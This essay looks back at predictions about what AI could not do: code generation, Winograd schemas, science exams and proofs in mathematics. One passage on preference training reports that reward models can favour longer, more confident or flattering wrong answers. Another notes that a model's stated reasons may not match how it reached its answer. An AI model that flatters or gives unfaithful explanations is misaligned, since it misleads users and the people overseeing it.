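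AI companies' own use of agents changed just as fast. According to iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026), Claude wrote less than 10% of the code merged into Anthropic's production software when the company launched its coding agent in February 2025, and over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic then reported in its stock-market prospectus that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and that engineers contributed, on average, over 45 times as much code per day that quarter as in 2024. Montoro (2026) points out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that Anthropic doesn't define a contribution in the prospectus or say how much of the code goes into use without human changes.

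Writing the code is only part of the job. In *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version of itself*, Huamani (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude "led" 26% of its model research and development in August, meaning that it completed most of a task from a high-level request, under human supervision. For about 90% of the work, Claude did at least large chunks under close direction.

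### Chollet's example as a test

Given the dentist's description, a current agent can choose a framework, lay out a database, write the pages and the code behind them, write tests, run everything and fix what breaks. It is hard to deny that the agent has read a product description and generated a codebase. Establishing whether the codebase is "appropriate", to use Chollet's word, takes more work.

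Software is usually checked with tests, which cover only the cases somebody thought of. For example, two patients might click on the last free slot at the same instant. If the program checks that the slot is free and then saves the booking in a separate step, both patients can pass the check before either booking is saved. Tests that make one booking at a time will never reveal this. An agent that writes both the program and its tests may well overlook this case in both.

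In August 2025, METR examined whether code that passes tests is also finished, by giving 18 tasks from large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's work passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but none of the successful changes that METR reviewed by hand was ready to merge. Typical faults were missing documentation, thin tests and untidy code, which matter mostly to whoever maintains the program later. The model was far behind the best by early 2026, so the percentages are out of date, but tests still can't show whether the next engineer will be able to follow the code.

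Security has a similar problem, because a program can do everything its users ask and still be insecure. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues had Copilot complete programs where a security mistake was likely, and found about 40% of the results vulnerable. In 2025 the security company Veracode ran a different test on more than 100 models and found flaws in 45% of the samples. Both tests used tasks with a known way to go wrong, so the rate in ordinary code should be lower. Still, over those four years models became much better at writing programs that work, and there is no sign of a comparable gain in security.

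Large existing systems are even harder to work on than a new booking site. In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents, directed by people, could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI published more detailed results in November. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours and handled 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs trained models.

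Reliability drops off faster than the headline horizons suggest. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success, but only 25 minutes for 80%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the gap is far wider in real work. Naam compared an extrapolation of METR's chart, 26.7 hours at 80% success, with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolation was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the companies' horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. Those estimates may be too low, since staff give agents some tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses. But the 80% figure matters more than the 50% one to anyone who has to rely on the result without redoing it.

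Agents also do worse when they have to decide what to build as part of the task. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), included a task in which models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

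### How the claims held up

Brynjolfsson and McAfee correctly described the record up to 2014. Their statement is now out of date, but it hasn't failed, because it wasn't a forecast.

Chollet's broad claim, that deep learning could not learn to program whatever the data, has failed. Codex was a deep network trained in the standard way, and it generated source code directly, the route he had thought less promising. He wrote "current deep learning techniques", and the transformer, the network design behind Codex, appeared a month after his post. But he had extended his argument to all machine learning, and a transformer is built from the same kind of smooth operations that he considered too limited.

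Chollet's specific example has failed for small products. It is still partly open for codebases that a team maintains for years, since people still direct and review the work. He also has a better defence here than for programming in general. Today's agents run a network in a loop, let it execute programs and have it try again after a failure, which looks much like the blend of learning and ordinary software that he predicted. That defence doesn't apply to Codex, which solved more than a quarter of its problems in one attempt without that support.

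Brooks was right about AI in 2018, but his "galaxy" comparison greatly overstated how far off AI programming was, since a useful tool arrived three years later. He gave no date for programming, but elsewhere in the essay he was "supremely confident" that an AI program would need more than fifty years to meet the requirements for an MIT degree, so he evidently didn't expect a useful programming tool by 2021.

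He had also expected that a tool able to understand code would send programmers' productivity "through the roof", but the productivity gain took longer. In a METR trial in early 2025, 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, though they believed it had sped them up. The tools in that trial predate the agents that Karpathy said began to work in December 2025.

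The specification argument doesn't show that AI can't program, because models now supply many of the details that Martin thought a person would have to write down. Martin was right that the world would never be rid of code, and Anthropic's engineers are contributing 45 times as much of it.

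## Why did failed tests of common sense and reasoning not show a lasting limit?

When Rodney Brooks put AI programming in another galaxy in 2018, part of his evidence was that no existing system could make sense of one very short routine. Researchers argued the same way about common sense and reasoning, and they had far more failures to point to, because the systems of the 2010s did badly on nearly every test of either. The argument gets from a wrong answer to a lasting limit like this:

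1. The system got this question wrong.
2. So it lacks the ability that the question calls for.
3. So the best systems of the day lack it too.
4. So no system of this kind will ever have it.

Only the first line is an observation. The same system might answer correctly if someone worded the question better, and a newer system might already answer it with any wording. The final step also needs a reason to expect the failure to continue.

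Turing (1950) objected to the final step before there were AI systems worth testing. He listed things people said no machine would ever do, such as learn from experience, use words properly, have a sense of humour, or enjoy strawberries and cream. He wrote that people usually offered no support for these claims, and he thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen. Those machines were ugly and each could do only one narrow job, so people concluded that machines had to be like that. Turing compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

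He also suggested that many of the limitations existed because most machines could store very little. Until shortly before he wrote, a machine that could hold even a thousand digits was very rare. A limit with that cause would end once machines could store enough. These points removed the main reason for being sure that no machine would ever use words properly, though they did not prove that one would.

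### Winograd schemas

In 2010, Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the most carefully designed test of common sense, the Winograd Schema Challenge. He named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first example. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) covers the test's history. Ernest Davis, who co-wrote the paper, also wrote most of the test's questions and collected the translation failures described earlier.

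A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two. In the standard example, the first sentence is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large." Here "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" refers to the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both, so a reader has to know that a thing won't fit if it is too big or its container is too small. Bar-Hillel's readers needed the same knowledge about the box in the pen.

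Because the sentences come in pairs, a simple trick such as always picking the nearer noun gets one right and the other wrong, for a score of 50%. Levesque also ruled out pairs that word association could solve. For example, a sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because "it" was going so fast would not qualify, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. In most studies, people got 90% to 96% of such questions right.

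The challenge ran as a contest only once, in 2016. The best of six systems scored 58% on 60 similar pronoun questions, and most of the others did no better than guessing.

In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, described a conference panel of eminent researchers, most of whom agreed that human-level AI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobcould achieve within two years. After a silence, one panellist named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and another named Winograd schemas. The best recent result on the schemas was between 50% and 60%, and the second panellist felt quite confident that no technique would reach 80% or 90% within two years.

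Yudkowsky inferred from the silence that the panel's confidence about the distant future was not based on any model of progress. That seems a little harsh, since finding the *least* impressive thing that AI still can't do takes time, and a researcher gains nothing by naming one in public.

These are some of the scores that Kocijan and colleagues list for the standard set of 273 sentences:

| Date | System | Score |
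|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A language model built for the purpose | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, trained further on pronoun questions | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, trained further on a large set of similar questions | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, with no further training | 88.3% |

(BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa is a version of it that learned from much more text.)

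The panellist's two-year forecast was right. It had about a year left to run when Yudkowsky wrote, and at the end of 2018 the best score on the full set was still well below 80%. Within another year, the best score was above 90%. Being right about two years was no indication of what would happen in the third, and it could not support a forecast of decades.

In February 2011, Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and make no progress on the problem of understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, said that a smart graduate student could probably work out how to solve it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that scored 72.5%.

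Kocijan and colleagues concluded that Hofstadter had been right. Some of the questions contained giveaways that made them easier than they looked. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired, and people talk about repairing roofs much more often than repairing trees. Other researchers found giveaways of this kind in 37 of the 273 sentences. Yanai Elazar and colleagues also blamed lenient scoring and leaks from the training data, and when they corrected for these problems, the scores of the models they tested fell sharply. Models that chose the right noun often couldn't pick the right explanation for their choice.

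The designers assumed that because people use common sense to work out the pronoun, a machine would have to as well. Bar-Hillel and Hofstadter made a similar assumption about translation. Failing the schemas in 2016 was good evidence that the systems of that time lacked common sense, because anyone who has it passes easily, but it gave little indication of what a later system would need to pass.

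The result therefore refuted the claim that machines could not resolve these pronouns, but not the larger claim that machines lack common sense. Still, people who held the larger claim had lost what they had considered their best test of it.

### An eighth-grade science exam

The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, under its chief executive Oren Etzioni, tested reasoning with school science exams. One question asks what happens to the particles in a block of iron when the block melts. They move faster, and a pupil who has never read this fact can work it out from knowing that melting involves heat and that heat speeds particles up.

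In September 2015 MIT Technology Review reported that the institute's program, Aristo, was not close to the 65% it needed to pass the fourth-grade exam. According to Etzioni, it scored about 75% on multiple-choice questions without diagrams and 45% on those with them. The institute then ran a public contest on eighth-grade questions, in which the best contestant scored 59.3%. In *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge*, Schoenick, Clark and colleagues (2016) asked whether successes such as AlphaGo's win at the board game Go were restricted to certain classes of problems.

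Three years later, Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019) reported in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* that Aristo scored 91.6% on eighth-grade questions and over 83% on twelfth-grade ones. Etzioni had been watching Aristo's scores for five years, so he was better placed than almost anyone to predict this, but he told GeekWire, "Even a year ago, no one would have anticipated such rapid progress."

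The institute's researchers had spent much of that time building modules that searched for facts and reasoned over them. Aristo still had eight modules in 2019, but the two based on BERT and RoBERTa accounted for most of its performance. The breakthrough came from these general language models, which other laboratories had trained on ordinary text and the institute trained further on exam questions.

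The headline overstates the result a little. Clark and colleagues left out every question that had a diagram or needed a written answer, which left only about a quarter of the eighth-grade exam. Peter Clark told GeekWire that Aristo struggled with questions about imaginary situations, such as what would happen to a plant if someone pulled off its leaves.

On the questions Aristo did attempt, the researchers checked for cheating more thoroughly than was usual at the time. They showed a model only the answer options, to see whether the wording gave the answer away. It scored 38%, where guessing would give 25%, so the options contained some clues but far too few to explain Aristo's 91.6%. When the researchers added four wrong options to each question, chosen to fool Aristo, its score fell by about ten points. They also tested Aristo on the exams from 2017 to 2019, which had not existed when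 the project began, and it averaged 93.3% on the eighth-grade papers.

### Juice, frogs and a bear

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has founded two AI companies, published some of the best-known lists of language-model blunders. In early 2020 he gave GPT-2 the beginnings of short passages to complete. In one, the speaker had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked them up, and GPT-2 put them at his mother's house. In another, two of six frogs left a log and three more joined, and GPT-2 gave the total as seventeen.

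That August, Marcus and Davis published a similar list for GPT-3. In one story, a thirsty person with a bad cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story by saying that the person was now dead. In another, a dining table was too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 suggested sawing the door in half. Marcus took such answers to mean that the models wrote fluently without understanding how the world works.

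When the blogger Scott Alexander reran the GPT-2 items on GPT-3 in 2022, the newer model got most of them right. The leading models of 2026 easily answer the ones about the frogs, the juice and the table. But those exact items are now all over the web, so they have the same problem as the Obama photograph.

The juice story is also a questionable test, because the GPT-3 of 2020 was trained only to continue text, and stories in which someone can't smell a suspicious drink and swallows it anyway tend to end badly. GPT-3 may have been wrong about grape juice, or it may just have written the usual ending for such a story. Asking it directly whether the mixture was safe would have been a fairer test.

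In a 2020 paper, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a theoretical argument that text alone cannot teach a system meaning, and they included examples of GPT-2 failing tests. In one test, a person being chased by a bear asks for help and has only some sticks. GPT-2 gave no useful advice. In another, GPT-2 failed to complete "Three plus five equals". Bender and Koller argued that neither GPT-2 nor any other model trained purely on text could do this sum.

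They presented the paper in July 2020. At the end of May, OpenAI had published its paper on GPT-3, which had also learned only from text. After seeing some worked examples, GPT-3 answered all of OpenAI's two-digit addition problems correctly. Current models can do the sum and give sensible advice about bears.

Bender and Koller were unlucky with their timing, but they were not unusual. In *Deep Nets*, Yuille and Liu (2018), two computer vision researchers at Johns Hopkins University, wrote that people often told them confidently that "Deep Nets can never do xxx" when the two researchers already knew that deep nets could. They gave no examples, so nobody can check how often this happened. But they had no reason to exaggerate deep learning's abilities, since they spent half of such conversations criticising it and expected it to have fundamental difficulties with complex images.

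### Underclaiming

Specialists sometimes deny that a system can do something it already does. Samuel Bowman, who studies language technology at New York University, attributed this partly to the way researchers cite one another. In *When Combating Hype, Proceed with Caution* (2021), he used the term *underclaiming* for describing systems as less capable than they are, and blamed the problem on a well-meant effort to avoid hype.

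His main example is a 2017 experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang. They took a standard test in which systems answer questions about a passage, and added a distracting sentence to each passage. The added sentences fooled the systems but rarely fooled people. The best system in the study fell from 81 points to 39 on the harder of two versions. BERT, released a year later, scored 64 on that version, and a 2019 model scored 69. Researchers still cited the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems", even in an award-winning paper from 2020.

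Studies of failure lag behind the newest models partly because someone has to release a model before anyone else can study its faults, and careful study takes time. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers analysing existing systems from a 2021 conference. None looked at a model newer than the summer of 2019, and five looked only at BERT. A reader who compared the newest successes with the newest studies of failure was therefore comparing different generations of model. On one set of Winograd schemas, BERT scored slightly below chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model of similar design, scored 96%.

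Some test sets also exaggerate failure by design. Their writers try questions on a particular model and keep only those it gets wrong. That model then scores zero on the test however good it is, and similar models will do badly too. Bowman thought such tests were useful for finding weaknesses, but a low score on one doesn't show how often a model fails in ordinary use.

Bowman (2023) returned to the subject after ChatGPT appeared. In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, he pointed out that a model often fails at a task and then succeeds when someone rewords the request. Telling a model to "think step by step" could make it do well on whole categories of problems that it would otherwise fail. In an experiment he cited, by Takeshi Kojima and colleagues, this instruction raised one model's score on a set of arithmetic word problems from 17.7% to 78.7% without any change to the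 model's weights. Anyone who had tested the model only without the instruction would have honestly reported that it could not do arithmetic word problems.

Bowman proposed a modest remedy. Researchers who report a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it. Marcus's lists were fair reports by that standard, because he named the models and they were among the strongest in the world at the time. People went wrong when they treated the lists as facts about language models in general.

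Bowman accepted that careful studies had found real weaknesses, including trouble with negation, and that nobody knew when they would go away. He also thought hype was worse in company publicity than in research papers, though he cited an early claim that machine translation had reached human parity as an example of severe overstatement in research.

### When a pass proves little

Success on a test can mislead too. The questions may have been in the training data, or the model may have used a clue that let it answer without reasoning. Critics who raise these objections have often been right, including about some of the Winograd schemas.

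Researchers can measure how much a leak matters. OpenAI found that many of the schemas had been in GPT-3's training data, though in a different format. GPT-3 scored only 2.6 points lower on the sentences that OpenAI's search had not flagged. Kocijan and colleagues report that another 2019 system reached 89% on a set whose test sentences came from an unreleased collection. Leakage therefore can't explain most of the rise from 58%. These results don't rule out shortcuts, however, since an unpublished sentence about a roof may contain the same kind of clue as a published one.

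If a model relies on a shortcut, changing the question slightly should reveal it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026), by researchers at Google, applies this idea to 544 questions that people find easy. The researchers built it from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so Bowman's warning applies and the scores probably understate how well models do on everyday questions. Even so, the five best of the 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try.

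Kelly and colleagues then counted a question as passed only if a model answered it correctly on repeated tries and on close variants. The average for the same five models dropped to 86%. The researchers argue that ordinary benchmarks show a model's best performance but not its worst.

Even a model that made random slips on only 3% of tries would get five in a row right only about 86% of the time, so the drop does not mean that the models were guessing. But random slips and gaps in understanding matter about equally to someone who wants to leave a model unsupervised. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. The best models now seldom fail on written questions that any adult could answer, the kind that produced Marcus's frog and juice examples.

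Sceptics complained in 2020 that models could not do simple reasoning, and in 2026 they complain that models cannot be relied on to do it every time. The later complaint is important and well supported, but it is about reliability and does not support the earlier one.

### Problems without a known answer

The strongest reply to the worry about leaks is to give a model a question that nobody has answered. In 2026, AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics.

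In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026) that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. By July, Anthropic's Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about when one set of polynomial formulas can undo another. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to check but a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. Hofstadter's suspicion of clever brute force doesn't fit this case, though it was reasonable for pronoun puzzles in 2011.

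The results became larger in the autumn. In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. A committee of outside experts accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026), but complained that it did not properly credit the human work it relied on. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was proved with AI in November.

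On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. The problem is whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space into itself, apart from trivial cases. The paper constructs a counterexample, so the answer is no. According to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), an internal model found the argument and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

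Other famous problems, including P versus NP, were still open in early December. Given this year's progress, it would be rash to conclude from the failures so far that AI cannot solve them.

Mathematicians disagree about what the successes mean. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for understanding, which is the real goal. Kocijan and colleagues had made a similar point about pronouns and common sense. But a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is worth having whatever produced it, while the answer to a Winograd schema was useful only as a sign of common sense.

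A proof is also unusually easy to trust, because a computer can check every step. Most reasoning at work can't be checked this way. One example is designing new AI tests, which models did so badly for METR.

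## Why did the line between structured and open-ended tasks fail?

Economists had long predicted that work like designing a new test would stay with people. Computers suit structured tasks, they argued, because someone can lay down every step in advance. Open-ended tasks, which have no complete set of rules and no single right answer, need a person. Practitioners took up much the same line in the 2010s. It was a better argument than a list of wrong answers, because it started from how computers work and so gave a reason to expect the failures to last. It goes like this:

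1. A computer can only follow rules.
2. So before a computer can do a task, a person has to write down the rules for doing it.
3. For some tasks, nobody can write down the rules.
4. So those tasks will stay with people.

### Knowing more than we can tell

The idea that some rules can't be written down comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can ride a bicycle, for example, but they can't explain how well enough to keep a child from falling off the first few times.

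In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the labour economists Levy and Murnane built a theory of work on this distinction. They argued that good jobs would increasingly require "expert thinking" (solving problems that have no routine solution) and "complex communication", such as persuading and explaining. They expected computers to keep improving, but thought this would only make both kinds of work more valuable. MIT News paraphrased Levy in 2005 as calling resourcefulness with non-routine tasks an "irreplaceably human" way of being smart.

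*How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands* (Levy and Murnane, 2005) arranged tasks by how hard they are to program. Issuing a boarding pass is easy because a programmer can work out the rules by logic. Predicting which borrowers will default is harder, but a statistical model can estimate a rule from past cases. The mortgage company Fannie Mae had done this with fourteen items from each application. Levy and Murnane put writing a legal brief and turning a truck left across traffic among the hardest tasks, because they thought nobody could produce either kind of rule for them.

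They named neural networks as one way to get a rule from past cases. But this weakens their argument, because Fannie Mae's statisticians got their rule by comparing old applications with what later happened to the loans, and never needed underwriters to explain their judgement. If a rule for mortgages can come from examples, a lawyer's inability to explain how to write a brief doesn't show that a rule for briefs can't.

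Levy and Murnane also pointed to the difficulty of getting information into a form that a computer can use, such as a doctor noticing that a patient is avoiding eye contact or a driver feeling the brake pedal. This was a serious problem in 2005, but it depended on the equipment and methods of the day, and they added "at least today" when describing the hardest tasks. In one of their examples, callers to MIT's switchboard had to give only a first and last name. The software would have struggled with someone who began "Oh, hi" and half-remembered a physics professor called Smith. Current voice assistants handle that easily, and driverless taxis turn left across traffic every day.

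Their collaborator David Autor, an economist at MIT, called the problem Polanyi's paradox. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), he wrote that a programmer must fully understand the steps of a task before making a machine simulate them precisely. But he described machine learning as an attempted "end-run" around the paradox, using the example of recognising a chair. A programmer who requires legs, arms, a seat and a back will exclude stools, and one who relaxes the list will include tables. A learning program needs no such list because it learns from many labelled pictures.

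Autor was unsure how far this would go. He thought a program might have difficulty inferring from pictures, however many it had, that people make chairs to sit on. A traffic cone looks a bit like a chair, but a person who thinks about human anatomy can tell that it isn't meant for sitting. He may have been right about pictures alone, but later models learned what chairs are for from text, much as Flamingo got its information about the things in its pictures.

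Learning from examples removes the assumption that a person has to write down the rules. The argument's other premises still hold. A neural network follows rules, since it multiplies and adds exactly as programmed, and people still can't say how they recognise a face. But it no longer follows that recognising faces will remain a human task.

The economist Daniel Susskind thought Autor had conceded too little. Autor had described learning programs as inferring the rules that people follow without knowing it. Susskind (2018), in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics*, replied that a machine's rules need not resemble anyone's. A machine that could only copy people's unspoken rules would presumably stop at about their level. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it played a move on the fifth line from the edge that experts had considered awful. A later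 version learned from three days of games against itself. Susskind's description fits learning by trial, as in Go, but Autor's fits pretraining on human text fairly well.

Susskind was sometimes too quick to call a task automated. He disputed an earlier claim that machines could not readily wait tables by citing the tablets that let diners at Chili's order and pay without a waiter. But the restaurant had handed part of the job to its customers rather than teaching a machine to wait tables. Autor had already described this approach of simplifying the work until a limited machine can do it.

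### The revised line

By the 2010s, anyone who followed the field knew that computers could learn things nobody could explain, so *The Second Machine Age* drew the line elsewhere. Brynjolfsson and McAfee reserved three abilities for people: coming up with new ideas, the most complex kinds of communication, and recognising patterns in a large frame. The frame is the information that might matter, which for a chess program is just the board and for a person is anything they can see, hear or remember.

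The economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne drew a similar line. People mostly remember their 2013 paper, *The Future of Employment*, for its estimate that 47% of American employment was at risk from computers, but they also had to decide what would keep the other jobs safe. Their *Future of Employment Presentation Slides* list social intelligence, creativity, and perception and manipulation as the bottlenecks to automation.

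Frey and Osborne started from these bottlenecks rather than finding them in their data. They and other researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, and a program then used features such as finger dexterity and persuasion to extend those judgements to 702 occupations. If the researchers were wrong about what machines would learn to do, the estimates would be wrong in the same way.

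Osborne later wrote in *Technology at work* that machine learning is "only effective where a task can be sufficiently well-defined". In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, the Oxford Martin School quoted Frey as expecting the 2013 bottlenecks to hold for the foreseeable future unless there were major breakthroughs. He also expected companies to limit generative AI, for the time being, to lower-stakes activities such as customer service, but three years later Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code.

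The claim about new ideas has failed only in part. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was a new idea by any ordinary standard, and mathematicians had missed it for decades. But a person had posed the question, and models did badly when METR asked them to design tests. Brynjolfsson and McAfee had distinguished answering questions from asking interesting new ones, and that distinction has held up better than their broader claim.

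### Ng's one-second rule

Andrew Ng, who had been the founding head of Google Brain and was running AI at the Chinese company Baidu, offered executives a simpler guide in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* (2016). He wrote that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon. His examples included spotting suspicious behaviour on security video and deciding whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian.

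Readers often took the rule to also mean that any task needing more than a second of thought was safe from automation. Ng didn't write that, and it doesn't follow from his rule. But even specialists made the inference. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017), in *What can machine learning do?*, took the rule to suggest that machine learning would do less well on games where the best move depends on remembering distant events.

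Practitioners had some excuse for drawing this line. Ng described the AI then in use as "extremely limited" because nearly all of it turned an input into a quick, simple response. He added that human intelligence does much more, and that there was "no clear path yet" to higher levels of machine intelligence. These were fair descriptions of AI in 2016, and he acknowledged that a breakthrough might come.

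The half that readers inferred has failed completely, as METR's time horizons show.

The half of the rule that Ng did write has held up less well than one might expect. Gary Marcus attacked it within months. In a 2017 lecture, *Artificial General Intelligence*, he showed a striped pattern that AlexNet, a famous network, classified as a school bus. He proposed a longer version of the rule, in which AI has "a fighting chance" if there is an enormous amount of directly relevant data and the new cases are not too different from the old ones. Mistakes like the school bus have become much rarer, but they still happen. Misread pictures caused most of the errors in the Google researchers' exam of easy questions, even though people read most pictures at a glance.

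How long a person needs for a task is therefore a poor guide to whether a machine can do it, since some slow tasks are easy for machines and some quick ones are hard. Levy and Murnane made the same point in 2004. They described how getting a machine to cross a crowded room and pick an apple out of a bowl of fruit, as a four-year-old can, proved much harder than people might have assumed forty years earlier, when a computer could already play good chess.

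### How unclear tasks got a clear objective

Training on one well-defined task can make a model good at many ill-defined ones, and the revised line did not account for this. Osborne's principle is still nearly true of training itself, because the procedure needs a number to raise or lower, and nobody can write a formula for a good letter of condolence.

In pretraining, the well-defined task is to predict the next token. The model gives every possible token a probability, and the procedure penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was 50% and about 4.6 if it was 1%. Every position in every document therefore has a right answer and a score, whether the document is a train timetable or a letter of condolence. To predict the letter well, a model has to learn that the writer will probably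 recall something particular about the person who died and probably won't mention any rent that person owed, and it can learn both without anyone stating them as rules.

Prediction alone doesn't favour good letters over bad ones. A pretrained model continues a text as its author might have, and plenty of authors write badly. Training on human preferences addresses this. People choose which of two answers to the same request they prefer, without having to explain why. This method uses the tacit knowledge Polanyi described, because someone who can't state the rules for a good letter can usually still recognise one.

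A separate network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r*, so that differences between the scores match people's choices:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If both answers have the same score, the formula predicts an even split. If A scores two points higher, it predicts that people will choose A about 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, then adjusts the language model to write answers that score well. The reward model can score far more answers than people could read.

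The basic method existed before Brynjolfsson and Mitchell published their article in December 2017. In June of that year, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used about 900 such choices to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that is hard to describe in a formula. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained partly in this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

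However, the reward model learns which answers raters prefer, and they may prefer an answer because it is longer, more confident or more flattering, even if it is wrong.

### The eight criteria

Brynjolfsson and his co-author Tom Mitchell, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon, gave the most careful version of the revised line. They listed eight features of tasks that suit machine learning:

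1. The task turns well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs, as in naming a dog's breed from a photograph. Users no longer have to meet this condition. A request can be vague, and the result can be an essay or a website.
2. Large sets of matching inputs and outputs exist, or someone can create them. Models still need a great deal of data, but they don't need a separate set for each task. GPT-3 did well on the Winograd schemas with no further training.
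3. The task gives clear feedback, with goals and measures that someone can define. Human preferences have loosened this condition without abolishing it, and models in 2026 are still stronger on work that a computer can check.
4. The task needs no long chains of reasoning that depend on background knowledge or common sense. This criterion has failed most clearly, since agents now do programming tasks that take people hours. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell made an exception for Go and chess, where a machine can play millions of games and always knows who won. That exception turned out to be important. Software tests and proof checkers can also grade any number of attempts automatically, so programming and mathematics became a little more like Go.
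5. Nobody needs a detailed explanation of how the system reached its decision. Models now explain themselves fluently, but the explanation may not describe the calculation that produced the answer. A doctor can check whether a model's reasons support its diagnosis, but shouldn't treat them as a record of how it got there.
6. The task tolerates errors and doesn't need a provably correct solution. This is still good advice for most work. But provably correct solutions have become one of AI's great successes, because a proof checker throws out the wrong attempts.
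7. The thing that the system learns about doesn't change quickly. A model's training data still ends at some date. Unlike the systems of 2017, however, it can read this morning's news or a new company policy before it answers, so it can often manage without retraining.
8. The task requires no special dexterity, physical skill or mobility. This criterion has held up best, although driverless taxis are an exception. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell blamed the state of robot hardware more than machine learning.

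They limited these criteria to the "currently dominant" form of machine learning, supervised learning, and expected other approaches to suit other tasks. Their claim was therefore about one method. It is hard to say whether that same method has since proved the claim wrong, because pretraining works very much like supervised learning, except that the text itself supplies the answers.

Brynjolfsson and Mitchell also relied less than most on the old line between structured and open-ended tasks. They expected chatbots to learn from sales transcripts and software to take over some creative work, such as designing a heat exchanger, wherever a computer could compare the solutions. They thought devising a winning legal strategy would be much harder.

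### A thoughtful report

In *The Second Machine Age*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee listed writing a thoughtful report on a complicated topic among the advances they considered unlikely. They also wrote "never say never" more than once, so these were cautious forecasts rather than claims of impossibility. They were cautious because they had once found Levy and Murnane's argument about driving convincing, and then rode in one of Google's driverless cars in 2012. Their caution about reports was wise too, because by February 2025 both Google and OpenAI were selling tools that searched the web and wrote long reports with references.

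Suppose a town council wants to know whether to replace its rural buses with minibuses that passengers book by phone. Nobody could write down the rules for a thoughtful answer, but a current agent can split the question into parts, such as the cost per passenger, who would lose out, and what happened in places that tried it. It can look for evidence on each part, run the council's passenger figures through a short program, then draft and revise the report. It has learned from pretraining what such reports usually contain, so it is likely to cover school transport even if the council forgot to ask. Preference training has pushed it towards reports that compare the options and reach a recommendation.

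The agent's frame is large, but it consists mostly of things someone has written down. The driver of the 7.40 bus may know that half the passengers are going to the same clinic and could easily share a minibus. An agent won't overhear those passengers, though it can suggest that the council talk to its drivers.

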